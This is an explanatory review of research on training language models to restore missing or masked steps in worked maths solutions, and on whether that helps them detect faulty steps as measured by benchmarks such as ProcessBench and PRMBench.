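# Training language models to fill in missing reasoning steps, and whether it helps them notice faulty ones

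## Missing steps, wrong steps and the question of transfer

One way to train a language model for mathematics is to take problems with worked solutions, hide or remove some of the steps, and have the model restore them. Researchers have mostly used this training to produce better problem solvers, but a model that fills gaps well might also notice when someone else's solution has a gap or a step that does not follow. Developers would like models to help supervise other models on work that people find hard to check, and Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, treat finding faulty steps as a foundation for that kind of supervision.

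### How a model learns from worked solutions

Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pre-training, the first phase, a model learns to guess hidden or upcoming words across an enormous body of text. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, call this self-supervised learning, because the text itself supplies the right answers and nobody has to write labels. Most of today's text generators learn from upcoming words. For a text with tokens w₁ to w_T, training adjusts the model so as to reduce the sum, over all positions t, of

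−log p(w_t | w₁, …, w_{t−1}),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3.

Supervised fine-tuning continues training the model with the same loss used in pretraining, but on a smaller set of chosen examples. In mathematics, each example is a problem with a worked solution, and the model learns to predict the solution's tokens in order, given the problem. A step is one unit of the solution, usually a sentence, a line or an equation.

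There are two ways to make a gap in such a text. Masking replaces part of it with a placeholder, which shows where the missing part was. Deletion removes a step and closes up the text, leaving no sign of the gap. Infilling means generating the missing part from the text before and after it.

The idea of training on blanks comes from masked-word pre-training. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of those with a placeholder, and trained a model to recover the originals from the words on both sides. They were inspired by the cloze task, a fill-in-the-blank exercise from 1953.

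A model that writes from left to right can normally use only the text before a blank to fill it. In *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022) moved a span from the middle of a document to the end, so that the model reads the document's opening and close before generating the middle. Rearranging a large share of the training text this way did not harm ordinary left-to-right generation. A gap-filling model is one that has learned infilling on worked solutions. Some methods hide tokens without requiring the model to infill them. One is masked-thought fine-tuning, which Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) used in *Masked Thought* and evaluated by problems solved.

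### One tank, four solutions

A tank contains 240 litres of water. Someone drains a quarter of it and then pours in 30 litres. How much water is in the tank now? Here is a correct solution, followed by three damaged versions of it.

| Version | First line | Second line | Third line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 240 / 4 = 60 | 240 − 60 = 180 | 180 + 30 = 210 |
| Second step masked | 240 / 4 = 60 | [blank] | 180 + 30 = 210 |
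| Second step deleted | 240 / 4 = 60 | 180 + 30 = 210 | |
| Second step wrong | 240 / 4 = 60 | 240 − 60 = 190 | 190 + 30 = 220 |

In the deleted version, a reader has to notice that no step derives 180. In the wrong version, the last step correctly adds 190 and 30 to get 220, but the answer is wrong because 190 came from an earlier mistake.

Robustness to errors means reaching the right result even when the context contains a mistake. One way to test it is to give a model the problem and the first two lines of the wrong version and let it continue. The model passes if it outputs 210, whether it writes that the subtraction should give 180 or simply writes 180 + 30 = 210 as though 190 had never appeared. It could even pass by ignoring the given lines and solving the problem afresh.

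In gap detection, the model must say where a step is missing, such as "between the first line and the second", or say that nothing is missing. Only the version with the step deleted can test this, since a placeholder shows the position. People differ somewhat on which steps are needed. A schoolteacher may want the subtraction written out, while an engineer would accept 180 without it, so any test has to fix a rule in advance. The easiest rule is to count whatever step the tester removed.

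In error detection, the model must identify the step that is wrong or unjustified, here the second, or say that every step is sound. Recomputing the answer is not enough, because getting 210 where the solution has 220 shows that something went wrong but not where. In both kinds of detection, the model can also raise a false alarm by reporting a sound step or a complete solution as faulty.

Experiments give some reason to treat robustness and detection separately. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that models can recover from errors planted in their own reasoning without being prompted to look for them, yet commonly miss simple ones. Another model wrote the planted errors, which may have made them easier to spot than a model's own mistakes. A mistake that has spread, like the 190 that appears twice in the wrong version of the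 tank example, should be harder still to spot. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) argues that a repeated wrong number gives the model stronger evidence that nothing is wrong, so recovery should be rarer than after an error in copying a number from earlier text.

Outside mathematics, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, restarted AI agents (models that carry out tasks through software tools) from a point just after an error, and scored whether they corrected the error separately from whether they completed the task. In AppWorld, an environment of personal apps, 40 of the 84 successful runs left the original error, sometimes a duplicate payment, in place.

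In mathematics too, a solution can reach the right answer despite a faulty step. Zheng and colleagues had experts read language models' solutions that ended in the correct answer. The experts found a faulty step in 3.5% of these solutions on grade-school problems and in 51.8% on the hardest set of olympiad-level problems. The solutions came from open models of 2024, and stronger models may well do better, but since faulty steps were more common on harder problems, a correct final answer is poor evidence that the steps are sound.

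### The hypothesis and the doubt

To restore a missing step, a model must work out what fits the steps around it, and the same knowledge should let it detect a step that doesn't fit. Suppose the second step of the tank problem is masked. The first line gives 60 litres to subtract, and the last line adds 30 to the missing number to get 210. Both lines imply that the missing number is 180. A model that can work this out has the information it needs to reject 190.

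One reason to doubt this transfer is that a model can restore a missing step without judging whether any step is correct. Training rewards it for writing 180, but never for writing "the second step is wrong". Detection is further complicated when a mistake carries through to the last line, as it can in the tank example. That line is then consistent with the incorrect 190, and only the text before the error conflicts with that value.

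### Scoring error detection

ProcessBench consists of 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems. For each one, the model must give the index of the earliest faulty step, or −1 if all steps are correct. Steps are numbered from 0, so the wrong version of the tank solution would have the label 1, and an answer of 2 would be marked wrong. Zheng and colleagues score only the first error because the correctness of later steps is debatable. In the tank example, 190 + 30 = 220 is valid arithmetic on a false premise, so two careful markers could disagree about whether that step is an error.

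The problems come from four existing collections, GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic), MATH (competition problems), and the mostly harder OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models wrote the solutions, so the mistakes occurred naturally. Experts with doctoral-level mathematics then marked the first error in each solution. Three experts read every solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The team discarded any solution on which no three readers agreed, which removed about 30% of the material, quite possibly including some of the hardest cases.

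The annotators' guidelines covered wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misapplied concepts and "completeness errors", meaning missing conditions or justifications that affect a solution's validity. A gap can therefore count as an error. But annotators did not have to record which type of error they found, so a ProcessBench score does not show how well a model detects gaps in particular. In the tank solution with the deletion, 180 is correct, and an annotator might well accept it.

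The benchmark's main score combines two accuracies. Let a be the percentage of faulty solutions in which the model names the right step, and b the percentage of sound solutions that it passes as sound. The score is their harmonic mean,

F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

Some invented numbers show why both accuracies matter. Suppose three checkers each read 100 faulty solutions and 100 sound ones.

| Checker | First error found (of 100 faulty) | Passed as sound (of 100 sound) | Plain average | F1 |
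|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 20 | 100 | 60 | 33 |
| Balanced | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Suspicious | 90 | 30 | 60 | 45 |

Ranking the checkers only by accuracy on faulty solutions would put the suspicious one first, although it raises 70 false alarms. Ranking them only by accuracy on sound solutions would favour the lenient one, but a program that always prints "no error" would do just as well. The plain average of the two accuracies is the same for all three checkers. F1 does separate them, because it can never exceed twice the lower accuracy. However, it gives faulty and sound solutions equal weight, which may not suit real use. If only 50 solutions in 1,000 are faulty, the suspicious checker finds 45 first errors and raises 665 false alarms. Any report of F1 should therefore include both accuracies.

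Some models are too lenient as checkers, and others are too strict. On the grade-school problems, Zheng and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct passed every sound solution but located only 15.5% of the first errors, for an F1 of 26.8. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct located 44.4% of the first errors but passed only 6.2% of the sound solutions, for an F1 of 10.9.

Those two are general language models prompted for a critique, whereas a process reward model is built to judge steps. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) define it as a model that estimates the probability that each step is correct, given the problem and the solution so far. Its ProcessBench answer is the first step whose probability falls below a threshold. They note that other researchers use the same name for models that estimate the chance of eventually reaching the right answer.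 Estimating that chance is closer to measuring robustness than to detecting errors, because a solution can recover from a wrong step.

*PRMBench* requires a judgment on every step and sorts the faults by type. To build it, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) took correct solutions from PRM800K, a dataset with human labels on each step, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite them to introduce a specified kind of fault. The benchmark has 6,216 cases and 83,456 step labels. The average solution has 13 steps, about two of them faulty. Volunteers inspected a tenth of the cases and accepted the alteration in over 92% of those, so a modest share of the labels is probably unreliable.

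Two of its nine categories are closest to the hypothesis. Step consistency covers steps that contradict each other, as when a solution gets 190 litres and then continues with 180 + 30. Prerequisite sensitivity covers reasoning that proceeds without a critical premise or condition. People scored 81.6 on prerequisite sensitivity, and no model that Song and colleagues tested scored above 63.3. This category is the closest either benchmark comes to testing gap detection, but the labels still apply to written steps, and a model never has to identify where a step is missing. The remaining categories include redundant steps, circular reasoning and rules applied in a field where they do not hold.

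PRMBench uses F1 in its more common sense. For faulty steps, it is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged steps that are faulty) and recall (the share of faulty steps that the model flags). A second F1 is calculated the same way for sound steps, and the overall PRMScore is a weighted sum of the two. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) describes the combination as an arithmetic mean, and the published figures fit equal weights. ReasonEval-7B, a process reward model, scored 90.8 on sound steps and 29.3 on faulty ones, which gives a PRMScore of about 60. That score looks respectable even though the model recognised only 21.2% of the faulty steps, against 95.5% of the sound ones. Most steps in the benchmark are sound, so a model that approves nearly everything gets a high F1 on sound steps.

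Scores for small specialised checkers have since risen. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) report an average F1 of 75.8 on ProcessBench and a PRMScore of 74.6 for a model with 14 billion parameters. On grade-school problems it located 62.3% of first errors and passed 93.4% of sound solutions, so it is still biased towards approving solutions. OpenAI's o1-mini scores 87.9 in their ProcessBench comparison, and the human PRMScore is 83.8. The general models in that comparison date from around 2024, so it does not show how well current systems can do.

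Like a gap-filling model, GPRM reads the steps both before and after the one it is evaluating. It flagged the wrong step in 37.6% of cases without the later steps and in 15.7% with them. However, Zhang and colleagues trained it on written diagnoses of steps, not on filling gaps.

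## Hiding tokens of the solution during fine-tuning

Masked-thought fine-tuning is a small change to supervised fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues hide random tokens in the worked solution that the model reads during training, but leave the tokens it must predict unchanged. The model still works from left to right, so when it predicts a hidden token, it sees only the text before it.

### How the training works

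Let q be the question and w₁ to w_T the tokens of its solution. For every solution token, the procedure makes an independent random choice. With probability r, the mask ratio, it puts a placeholder in the token's place, and otherwise it keeps the token. Call the damaged solution s₁ to s_T. Training then reduces the sum, over all positions t, of

−log p(w_t | q, s₁, …, s_{t−1}).

Ordinary fine-tuning has w₁ to w_{t−1} after the bar instead, and nothing else in the loss differs.

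In the tank problem, if each number and sign counts as one token and the random choices hide 60 both times it occurs, the model has to make these predictions, among others.

| What the model reads after the question | What it must predict |
|---|---|
| 240 / 4 = | 60 |
| 240 / 4 = [blank] | 240 |
| 240 / 4 = [blank], 240 − | 60 |
| 240 / 4 = [blank], 240 − [blank] | = |
| 240 / 4 = [blank], 240 − [blank] = | 180 |

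In the top row, the model predicts 60 as in ordinary fine-tuning, because the blank enters the input only after that prediction. With the intact solution, a model can then reach 180 by subtracting the number right next to it. With the blanks, it has to go back to the question, or to 240 / 4, and work out a quarter of 240.

Chen and colleagues leave the question whole because they assume it contains no errors, and they report that hiding parts of it did not improve results. They set the mask ratio at 0.4 for GSM8K and at 0.1 or 0.2 for MATH, whose solutions have denser formulas. The ratio starts at zero and rises steadily over roughly the first two thirds of the training steps. With a final ratio of 0.4, about 27% of solution tokens are hidden over the whole run. This warm-up helped at high ratios, while low ratios worked without it. The procedure chooses new positions each time, so a model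 that goes through the same solution ten times is trained on ten different versions of it.

### Results on Llama 2 and Mistral 7B

The main comparisons used two open models from 2023, each with about 7 billion parameters. The GSM8K and MATH scores below are percentages of problems solved, averaged over three runs.

| Base model | Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary fine-tuning | Masked thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
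| Llama 2 | GSM8K | GSM8K | 41.6 | 47.1 |
| Mistral 7B | GSM8K | GSM8K | 60.9 | 64.0 |
| Llama 2 | MATH | MATH | 7.6 | 8.9 |
| Mistral 7B | MATH | MATH | 16.6 | 17.4 |
| Llama 2 | GSM8K | MATH | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Mistral 7B | GSM8K | MATH | 11.3 | 10.6 |
| Llama 2 | GSM8K | GSM-IC | 48.0 | 59.2 |

These results are dated, since current models solve nearly all of GSM8K. Even at the time, the gain was largest when a weak model was trained on a small dataset. GSM8K and MATH each have about 7,500 training problems. When Mistral was trained on MetaMathQA, which has 395,000 examples written with help from a larger model, hiding tokens raised its GSM8K score only from 78.0 to 79.5.

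Training on GSM8K did not improve scores on MATH, as the table shows. On science and general reasoning tests, the average change ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 2.5, depending on the base model and the training data. Chen and colleagues also tried the method on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset with little mathematics, and models trained with and without it got identical scores for reply quality. They concede that they cannot measure in advance which data will suit the method and have not tried it on a mixture of reasoning data and general instructions.

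Masked thought also got more training in this comparison. On the small datasets it ran for 10 epochs (passes through the data), while the baseline ran for 3. Chen and colleagues justify this by reporting that extra epochs made the baseline's results more variable without improving them. Two of the Mistral comparisons provide better evidence, because the paper's list of settings shows that both methods ran for 3 epochs. Masked thought still scored higher, by 0.8 points on MATH and 2.5 on an enlarged version of GSM8K. So the extra epochs probably don't explain the whole gain, though they may explain part of it.

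A later rerun did not reproduce the five-point gain. *ClozeMath* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a rival method, reports GSM8K scores of 70.2 with masked thought and 71.6 with ordinary fine-tuning. On 1,319 test problems, a difference of that size could easily be chance. The rerun used a newer model built for mathematics and a lighter form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights.

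GSM-IC contains about 58,000 GSM8K questions with an irrelevant sentence added. In the tank problem, the sentence might be that a neighbour's tank holds 500 litres. Both models in the last row of the table score higher on GSM-IC than on GSM8K, so the underlying problems must be easier on average, and only the 11.2-point difference between the two models means much. With the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the difference was 10.3 points, from 58.8 to 69.1.

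A second baseline makes this result more interesting. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a fine-tuned model writes 100 new solutions to each training problem, and the ones that reach the right answer join the training set. This took the smaller Llama 2 to 47.6 on GSM8K, about level with masked thought, but only to 52.2 on GSM-IC. Two models that solve equally many clean problems can evidently differ a good deal in how well they ignore a distraction. (Combining the two methods gave 51.4 on GSM8K, so they do not merely duplicate each other.)

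### What kind of damage helps

Using Llama 2 and GSM8K, Chen and colleagues compared replacing tokens with blanks to several other ways of corrupting them. Some of the alternatives were standard methods for preventing overfitting, which is when a model memorises its training examples instead of learning something more general.

| Change to what the model reads in training | GSM8K score |
|---|---|
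| None | 41.6 |
| 40% of solution tokens become blanks | 46.7 |
| 40% of solution tokens become random tokens | 47.1 |
| 40% become the model's own guesses, mostly likely ones | 41.1 |
| 40% become the model's own guesses, nearly random ones | 47.1 |
| Half of the internal values of every solution token set to zero | 43.1 |
| 20% of question tokens blotted out | 36.3 |

The headline figure of 47.1 therefore comes from training with wrong tokens rather than blanks, although the two results are too close to rank. Replacing tokens with plausible guesses, often near-synonyms, gave no improvement, and adding weak random noise to the tokens had little effect. Corrupting tokens in the solution helps when it removes their meaning completely and leaves enough of the other tokens intact, but corrupting tokens in the question is harmful.

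Here too the loss rewards only the correct continuation, so training a model on wrong tokens may not make it good at spotting them.

Another comparison helps show whether the model benefits from practice at bridging gaps. Predicting the token straight after a damaged one is harder than usual because the nearest piece of context is missing. Chen and colleagues left those predictions out of the loss, so the model still read the damaged text but wasn't trained to continue directly from a damaged token. It scored 45.0, a gain of 3.4 points compared with the original 5.5, so most of the gain came from reading damaged solutions, and bridging the gaps added the rest.

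This fits the view that masking works as regularisation, the general name for measures against overfitting. Ten passes through 7,500 problems give a model plenty of opportunity to memorise. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, studied the same idea in pre-training, where models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters went through a fixed body of text many times. They added a second loss to the ordinary one, computed on a randomly masked copy of the text:

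L = L(x) + λ L(x̃),

where x is the clean text, x̃ the masked copy and λ a weight. The addition lowered the loss on unseen text at every model size, from 3.347 to 3.317 for the largest. They estimate that it was worth about 1.3 times as much original training text.

Xu and colleagues' experiments also suggest that a poorly regularised baseline can exaggerate the benefit of masking. Masked diffusion language models, which write text by repeatedly filling masked positions, had seemed to learn much more from repeated data than left-to-right models. When Xu and colleagues applied strong weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, to both kinds of model, their losses became comparable. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) similarly reports that random masking accounts for most of the diffusion models' advantage, but that well-chosen conventional regularisation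 can give left-to-right models the same kind of benefit. Chen and colleagues did test other kinds of noise, but a baseline with carefully tuned weight decay might have narrowed the gap. Xu and colleagues' results suggest it would not have closed the gap entirely, since masking still helped when added to strong weight decay.

### Relying on the question instead of the last step

Chen and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. In ordinary fine-tuning, every earlier step is correct. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) describes this as an implicit signal that all preceding steps can be trusted. That signal is false when the model writes its own solutions, and the model continues from its own mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias. Chen and colleagues add that correct training text encourages a shortcut.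 The number needed for the next calculation is usually just to the left, so the model can learn to copy it and neglect the question. Hiding tokens at random makes this shortcut unreliable.

In one of their examples of this kind of mistake, three people in a family of five eat three eggs each a day and the others eat two each. The ordinary model calculated 5 − 3 = 2 and treated the result as the number of eggs the others eat. The model trained with masked thought wrote that 2 people remain, multiplied by two eggs each, and got the right total.

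To measure the effect more generally, the researchers took 300 samples from the GSM8K test set, altered the earlier number in each pair of numbers, and checked whether the later one changed. If it did, they counted the later number as dependent on the earlier one. Within the solution, masked-thought training weakened dependence on nearby numbers and strengthened dependence on distant ones. Dependence on numbers in the question rose at every distance. That rise also appeared with Mistral and with other training sets, while the drop in dependence on nearby numbers varied by dataset. Training on Alpaca barely changed these patterns, which fits with the lack of any gain there.

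The measurement detects changes in a number but not whether they are correct, so greater dependence does not necessarily mean better reasoning. Pham and colleagues object that when a later step follows from an earlier one and has no direct connection to the question, random masking can teach the model a spurious link between that step and the question. Chen and colleagues acknowledge they have not proved that the shift in dependence is the only cause of the improvement.

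A related method produced a similar change of focus. *Mask-Enhanced Autoregressive Prediction* (Zhuang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) hides 15% of the tokens during pre-training and otherwise trains the model from left to right as usual. In fine-tuning, the model reads an intact example followed by a copy with some answer tokens hidden, and only its predictions of the hidden tokens count towards the loss. When asked questions whose answer was in only one of 20 documents, Llama-3-8B fine-tuned this way answered 37.3% correctly on average, against 25.6% after ordinary fine-tuning for twice as many epochs. In models pre-trained with the method, hidden positions received about half the usual attention (the weight that a model gives to each earlier token), which left more for the rest of the text. The findings support the GSM-IC result, since finding the relevant document is similar to ignoring an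 irrelevant sentence, but neither task tests whether a model notices errors.

### The altered digit

The experiment that comes closest to error detection uses a single GSM8K problem. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three for breakfast, uses four for baking and sells the rest at $2 each, and the question is how much she earns a day. Chen and colleagues gave each model the problem and the opening of a solution. The opening gives the goal of finding how many eggs are left after Janet eats three for breakfast, then begins the subtraction with "16 eggs/day − 3 eggs/day". They replaced the 3 in the subtraction with each digit n from 0 to 9 and let the model continue.

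With n = 1, the ordinary model continued with 16 − 1 = 15. The model trained with masked thought continued with 16 − 3 = 13.

They also ran the reverse test, changing the "three" in the question to another number and leaving the opening of the solution alone. A model that prioritizes the question should then use the new number. The table gives the share of the ten variants in which each model followed the correct source.

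| Training | Digit in the solution altered, model uses 16 − 3 | Question altered, model uses the question's new number |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Masked thought with random tokens | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Masked thought with blanks | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Since the ten digits include 3 itself, one variant in each column is unaltered, which presumably explains the ordinary model's 0.1. If so, the ordinary model resisted none of the nine real alterations to the solution, the blank-trained model resisted three, and the random-token model resisted all nine.

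The two columns together make it doubtful that the model simply goes back to the question for the number. When the experimenters altered the digit in the solution, the word "three" remained earlier on the same line, so the model could have taken the right number from there. When they altered the question instead, that word supported the old number, and even the random-token model followed the question in only three of the nine real cases. The nearby word may well explain much of the result. In a further check, with no competing number left in the text, all three models followed the question.

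These proportions come from ten variants of one problem, though Chen and colleagues write that the changes were consistent across other samples. The random-token and blank-trained models behaved very differently here but solved almost the same share of GSM8K (47.1% and 46.7%). If resisting a wrong digit were the main source of the improvement, those scores would probably differ more.

The test measures robustness. GSM8K solutions repeat each calculation in brackets before giving its result, and after the model's continuation the full line reads "16 eggs/day − 1 eggs/day = «16−3=13» 13 eggs/day". The false subtraction is still there, and the line now equates 16 − 1 with 13. The model reaches the right number of eggs but does not report an error. For someone using it to check the solution, the only sign of a problem would be that it gives 13 instead of 15.

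The model might be able to point out the error if asked, but the experiment did not test this. There is also some reason to think it could not. A model trained on solutions in which up to 40% of the tokens are random has learned to disregard tokens that do not fit. This helps it solve the problem, but a checker has to compare those tokens with the rest of the solution. The blank-trained model never had to learn to distrust tokens, because every token it could see in training was correct, which may be why it followed the wrong digit more often.

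*Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) tested the same ability in 13 models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It gave them the opening of a GSM8K solution in which one equation had a false result, such as 9 × 4 = 15, and used 100 problems for each type of damage. Compared with a clean opening, the false result made small models lose 50 to 60% of their accuracy, and larger models lost far less. Removing steps lowered small models' accuracy by only about 10%. This study also scored only the final answer. It did not use masked-thought training, but its results suggest that the weakness such training addresses in Llama 2 shrinks as models grow, at least for wrong arithmetic.

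### Right answers with wrong steps

A model that attends less to its own previous step might reach correct answers through incoherent steps. Chen and colleagues checked for this by having GPT-4 judge the individual steps of 200 solutions from each model, given a reference solution. The ordinary model produced 70 correct answers, 2 of which had a faulty step. The model trained with masked thought produced 75, 3 of which had a faulty step. Overall, 51.6% of the ordinary model's steps were correct, compared with 54.0% for the model trained with masked thought.

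In one of the five faulty cases, a cyclist rides 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution gives 40 miles as the distance between the stops, subtracts 15, and gives the resulting 25 as the distance from the second stop to the end. The answer is correct, but both steps describe the wrong stretch of road. The counts of 2 and 3 rule out a large increase in such cases but are too small to show much else, especially since GPT-4's judgments were right only 92% of the time.

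GPT-4 also sorted the errors in 300 solutions from each model. The ordinary model had 173 wrong solutions, and the model trained with hidden tokens had 151. Errors of understanding, where a solution misread the problem or a step did not follow from the ones before, fell from about 135 to 113, while arithmetic errors rose from about 10 to 15. Solutions that went wrong because they lacked a single step fell from about 27 to 23, but their share of all errors barely changed, from 15.6% to 15.2%. Training on solutions with hidden tokens, for ten passes over a small dataset, did not make Llama 2 much less likely to skip a step.

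## Restoring equations and steps from both sides

A model trained with masked thought can use only the text before a blank, so it cannot work out the second line of the tank solution from the last. Infilling makes that possible. Two methods from 2025 train models to infill worked solutions. ClozeMath hides equations, and MathFimer hides whole steps.

### How a left-to-right model learns to infill

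Bavarian and colleagues moved the middle of a document to its end so that a left-to-right model could infill it. The model reads the opening (the prefix), then the ending (the suffix), and predicts the middle last, with a marker before each part. If the middle is the second step of the tank solution, the model reads 240 / 4 = 60 and then 180 + 30 = 210 before it predicts 240 − 60 = 180. To fill a gap in a new text, a user gives the model the prefix and the suffix, followed by the marker for the middle. The model writes until it produces an end marker, which signals that the new text has connected to the suffix.

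Bavarian and colleagues kept all three parts in the loss, which their preliminary experiments suggested was crucial to avoid harming ordinary generation. Models can learn infilling during pre-training without extra training, but learning it afterwards takes much more. The team took a model pre-trained on 100 billion tokens without infilling and fine-tuned it in 16 different ways. Only one run caught up with a model trained on infilling from the start, and it took another 50 billion tokens. A small amount of fine-tuning did give the model some ability to infill. The team cut documents at random characters, but expected more meaningful spans to work better.

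When the suffix is unrelated to the prefix, the model tends to write a very long middle and usually reaches its length limit before connecting the two. For example, one prompt starts with a dentist about to pull out all of someone's teeth and ends with the defeat of the Ottomans in the First World War. A missing end marker is therefore a rough sign that the prefix and suffix do not fit together. It would be an unreliable warning, though, because the model also fails to stop on easy prompts, such as a list of sentences about animals.

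Similar exercises appeared earlier in formal mathematics, where software can check each statement. In *IsarStep*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2020) trained models on 820,000 examples to restore a missing proposition in a proof, such as "a is even" between 2b² = a² and the claim that a = 2c for some integer c. The best model reproduced the original proposition in 24.3% of cases, or 29.4% when alternatives accepted by automatic provers were counted. In *Mathematical Reasoning via Self-supervised Skip-tree Training*, Rabe, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained models to restore complete subexpressions hidden from formal statements. These models restored 41% of missing assumptions within eight attempts, compared with at most 3% for models trained to restore arbitrary runs of tokens.

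### ClozeMath: hiding the equations and keeping the words

Pham and colleagues reason that the words of a solution describe the general approach, while the equations are specific to the problem. ClozeMath therefore hides only equations. Suppose the tank solution reads: "A quarter of the water is 240 / 4 = 60 litres. Draining it leaves 240 − 60 = 180 litres. After the refill there are 180 + 30 = 210 litres." ClozeMath turns this solution into three infilling examples, each showing the question and all the words.

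| Equations the model can read | Equations it must restore, in order |
|---|---|
| None | 240 / 4 = 60, 240 − 60 = 180, 180 + 30 = 210 |
| 240 / 4 = 60 | 240 − 60 = 180, 180 + 30 = 210 |
| 240 / 4 = 60, 240 − 60 = 180 | 180 + 30 = 210 |

Let q be the question, y the solution and e₁ to e_k its equations. The training objective has two parts,

L = L_lm + L_tf.

L_lm is the ordinary fine-tuning loss for the complete solution. L_tf is the infilling loss, the sum over all starting points t from 1 to k of

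−log p(e_t, …, e_k | q, y without e_t, …, e_k).

A solution with many equations produces many infilling examples, so Pham and colleagues duplicate the ordinary examples to keep the two kinds roughly equal in number. In a group of simultaneous equations, which have no natural order, they hide a random half.

They reveal equations from first to last because each one depends only on those before it. The model therefore never sees a later equation while restoring an earlier one, so it cannot subtract 30 from 210 to find the 180. The right-hand side mainly gives it wording, such as the mention of a refill, although the words in some solutions contain numbers.

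ClozeMath also lets each token in the prompt attend to the tokens on both sides of it. The prompt is everything before a separator, meaning the question and the solution with its blanks. After the separator, the model restores the equations from left to right as usual. Test problems have no blanks, and the model just writes a solution.

Pham and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, using DeepSeek-Math-7B, an open model for mathematics, and GSM8K. The last column gives their percentages as numbers of problems solved.

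| Training | GSM8K score | Solved, of 1,319 |
|---|---|---|
| ClozeMath | 74.22 | 979 |
| Equation infilling without two-way attention | 72.71 | 959 |
| Two-way attention without infilling | 71.79 | 947 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.57 | 944 |
| Infilling random spans instead of equations | 71.19 | 939 |
| Masked thought | 70.20 | 926 |

The choice of what to hide during training evidently matters. Training the model to fill in random spans, which covered 15% or 50% of a solution depending on their length, worked no better than ordinary fine-tuning, while training it to fill in equations let it solve 40 more problems. Two-way attention helped only when combined with equation infilling. Each result comes from a single run, however, and the choice of test problems alone could shift any score by about 2.4 points either way. The lead over random spans is probably real, but differences of half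 a point are too small to interpret.

It is unclear why masked thought did not beat ordinary fine-tuning here. Pham and colleagues do not report their mask ratio, and Chen and colleagues had set theirs separately for each dataset. The lighter fine-tuning may matter too, since it probably leaves less overfitting for masked thought to prevent.

With other models, ClozeMath's lead over masked thought was larger, such as 70.00 against 64.82 with Llama-3.1-8B. But Pham and colleagues report ordinary fine-tuning only for DeepSeek-Math on GSM8K, so some of that lead could exist because masked thought did worse than ordinary fine-tuning would have. The lead also depends on how the model produces its answers. When DeepSeek-Math wrote nine solutions to each problem and chose the answer it was most confident in overall, ClozeMath scored 77.10 and masked thought 76.50. On variants of GSM8K problems with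 one added condition, ClozeMath led by 49.25 to 44.25, but with two added conditions both methods scored about 20.

### The charge of spurious links

Pham and colleagues illustrate their objection to masked thought with an algebra problem. The first step of the solution expresses the question as an equation with a variable b, and the later steps transform that equation. Masked thought can blank out the definition of b and still require the model to predict 4·b = 24. The question is then the largest intact piece of text, so the model may learn to link 4·b = 24 directly to it. ClozeMath avoids this because the model can always read the earlier equations or has just restored them.

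The danger should be smaller in arithmetic. If 60 is blank in the tank solution, the model can recalculate it from the question, whereas b means nothing without its definition. That would fit the lower mask ratio that Chen and colleagues chose for MATH, though they attributed their choice to the dataset's denser formulas.

The evidence for the charge is indirect. Besides a diagram, Pham and colleagues offer three selected problems that the masked-thought model got wrong. In one, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The model doubled Seattle's 20 to get Toulouse's number. A model that habitually takes numbers from the question could make this mistake, since the question states Seattle's 20 but not Charleston's 80. But models make such mistakes for other reasons too, and nobody measured whether masked thought made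 them more common. Chen and colleagues did find that their training made later numbers depend more on the question, but this could equally be the benefit they describe or the fault that Pham and colleagues suspect.

### MathFimer: restoring a step and then adding new ones

*MathFimer* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to fill in a whole missing step from the complete steps on both sides. The team started from NuminaMath-CoT, a collection of 853,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. They divided the solutions into steps by rule, cutting at phrases such as "Step 1" or "Next" and otherwise where a sentence begins a new operation. Three times for each problem, they picked a step at random to be the missing one, which gave 2.5 million examples. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model for mathematics, on these examples.

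The examples have the order prefix, suffix, middle, but only the middle counts towards the loss. If P stands for the steps before the gap, S for the steps after it and m₁ to m_n for the tokens of the missing step, training reduces the sum over t of

−log p(m_t | q, P, S, m₁, …, m_{t−1}).

Leaving the prefix and suffix out of the loss might harm ordinary generation, but this model only needs to fill gaps. (Other researchers reward a model for reconstructing the original text instead of training it to imitate that text token by token.) In the tank problem, the model can now infer the missing content from the text on both sides of the gap. This kind of inference makes transfer to error detection plausible.

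Yan and colleagues use the gap-filling model to improve training data for other models. They give it a finished solution and have it write a new step between every pair of consecutive steps, with all the earlier steps as the prefix and all the later ones as the suffix. Nothing important is missing at most of these points, but the model writes a step anyway because every training example had one to restore. If the solution is already detailed, the model tends to write a near copy of the step that follows. The team therefore discards any new step whose similarity to the next original step exceeds 0.8.

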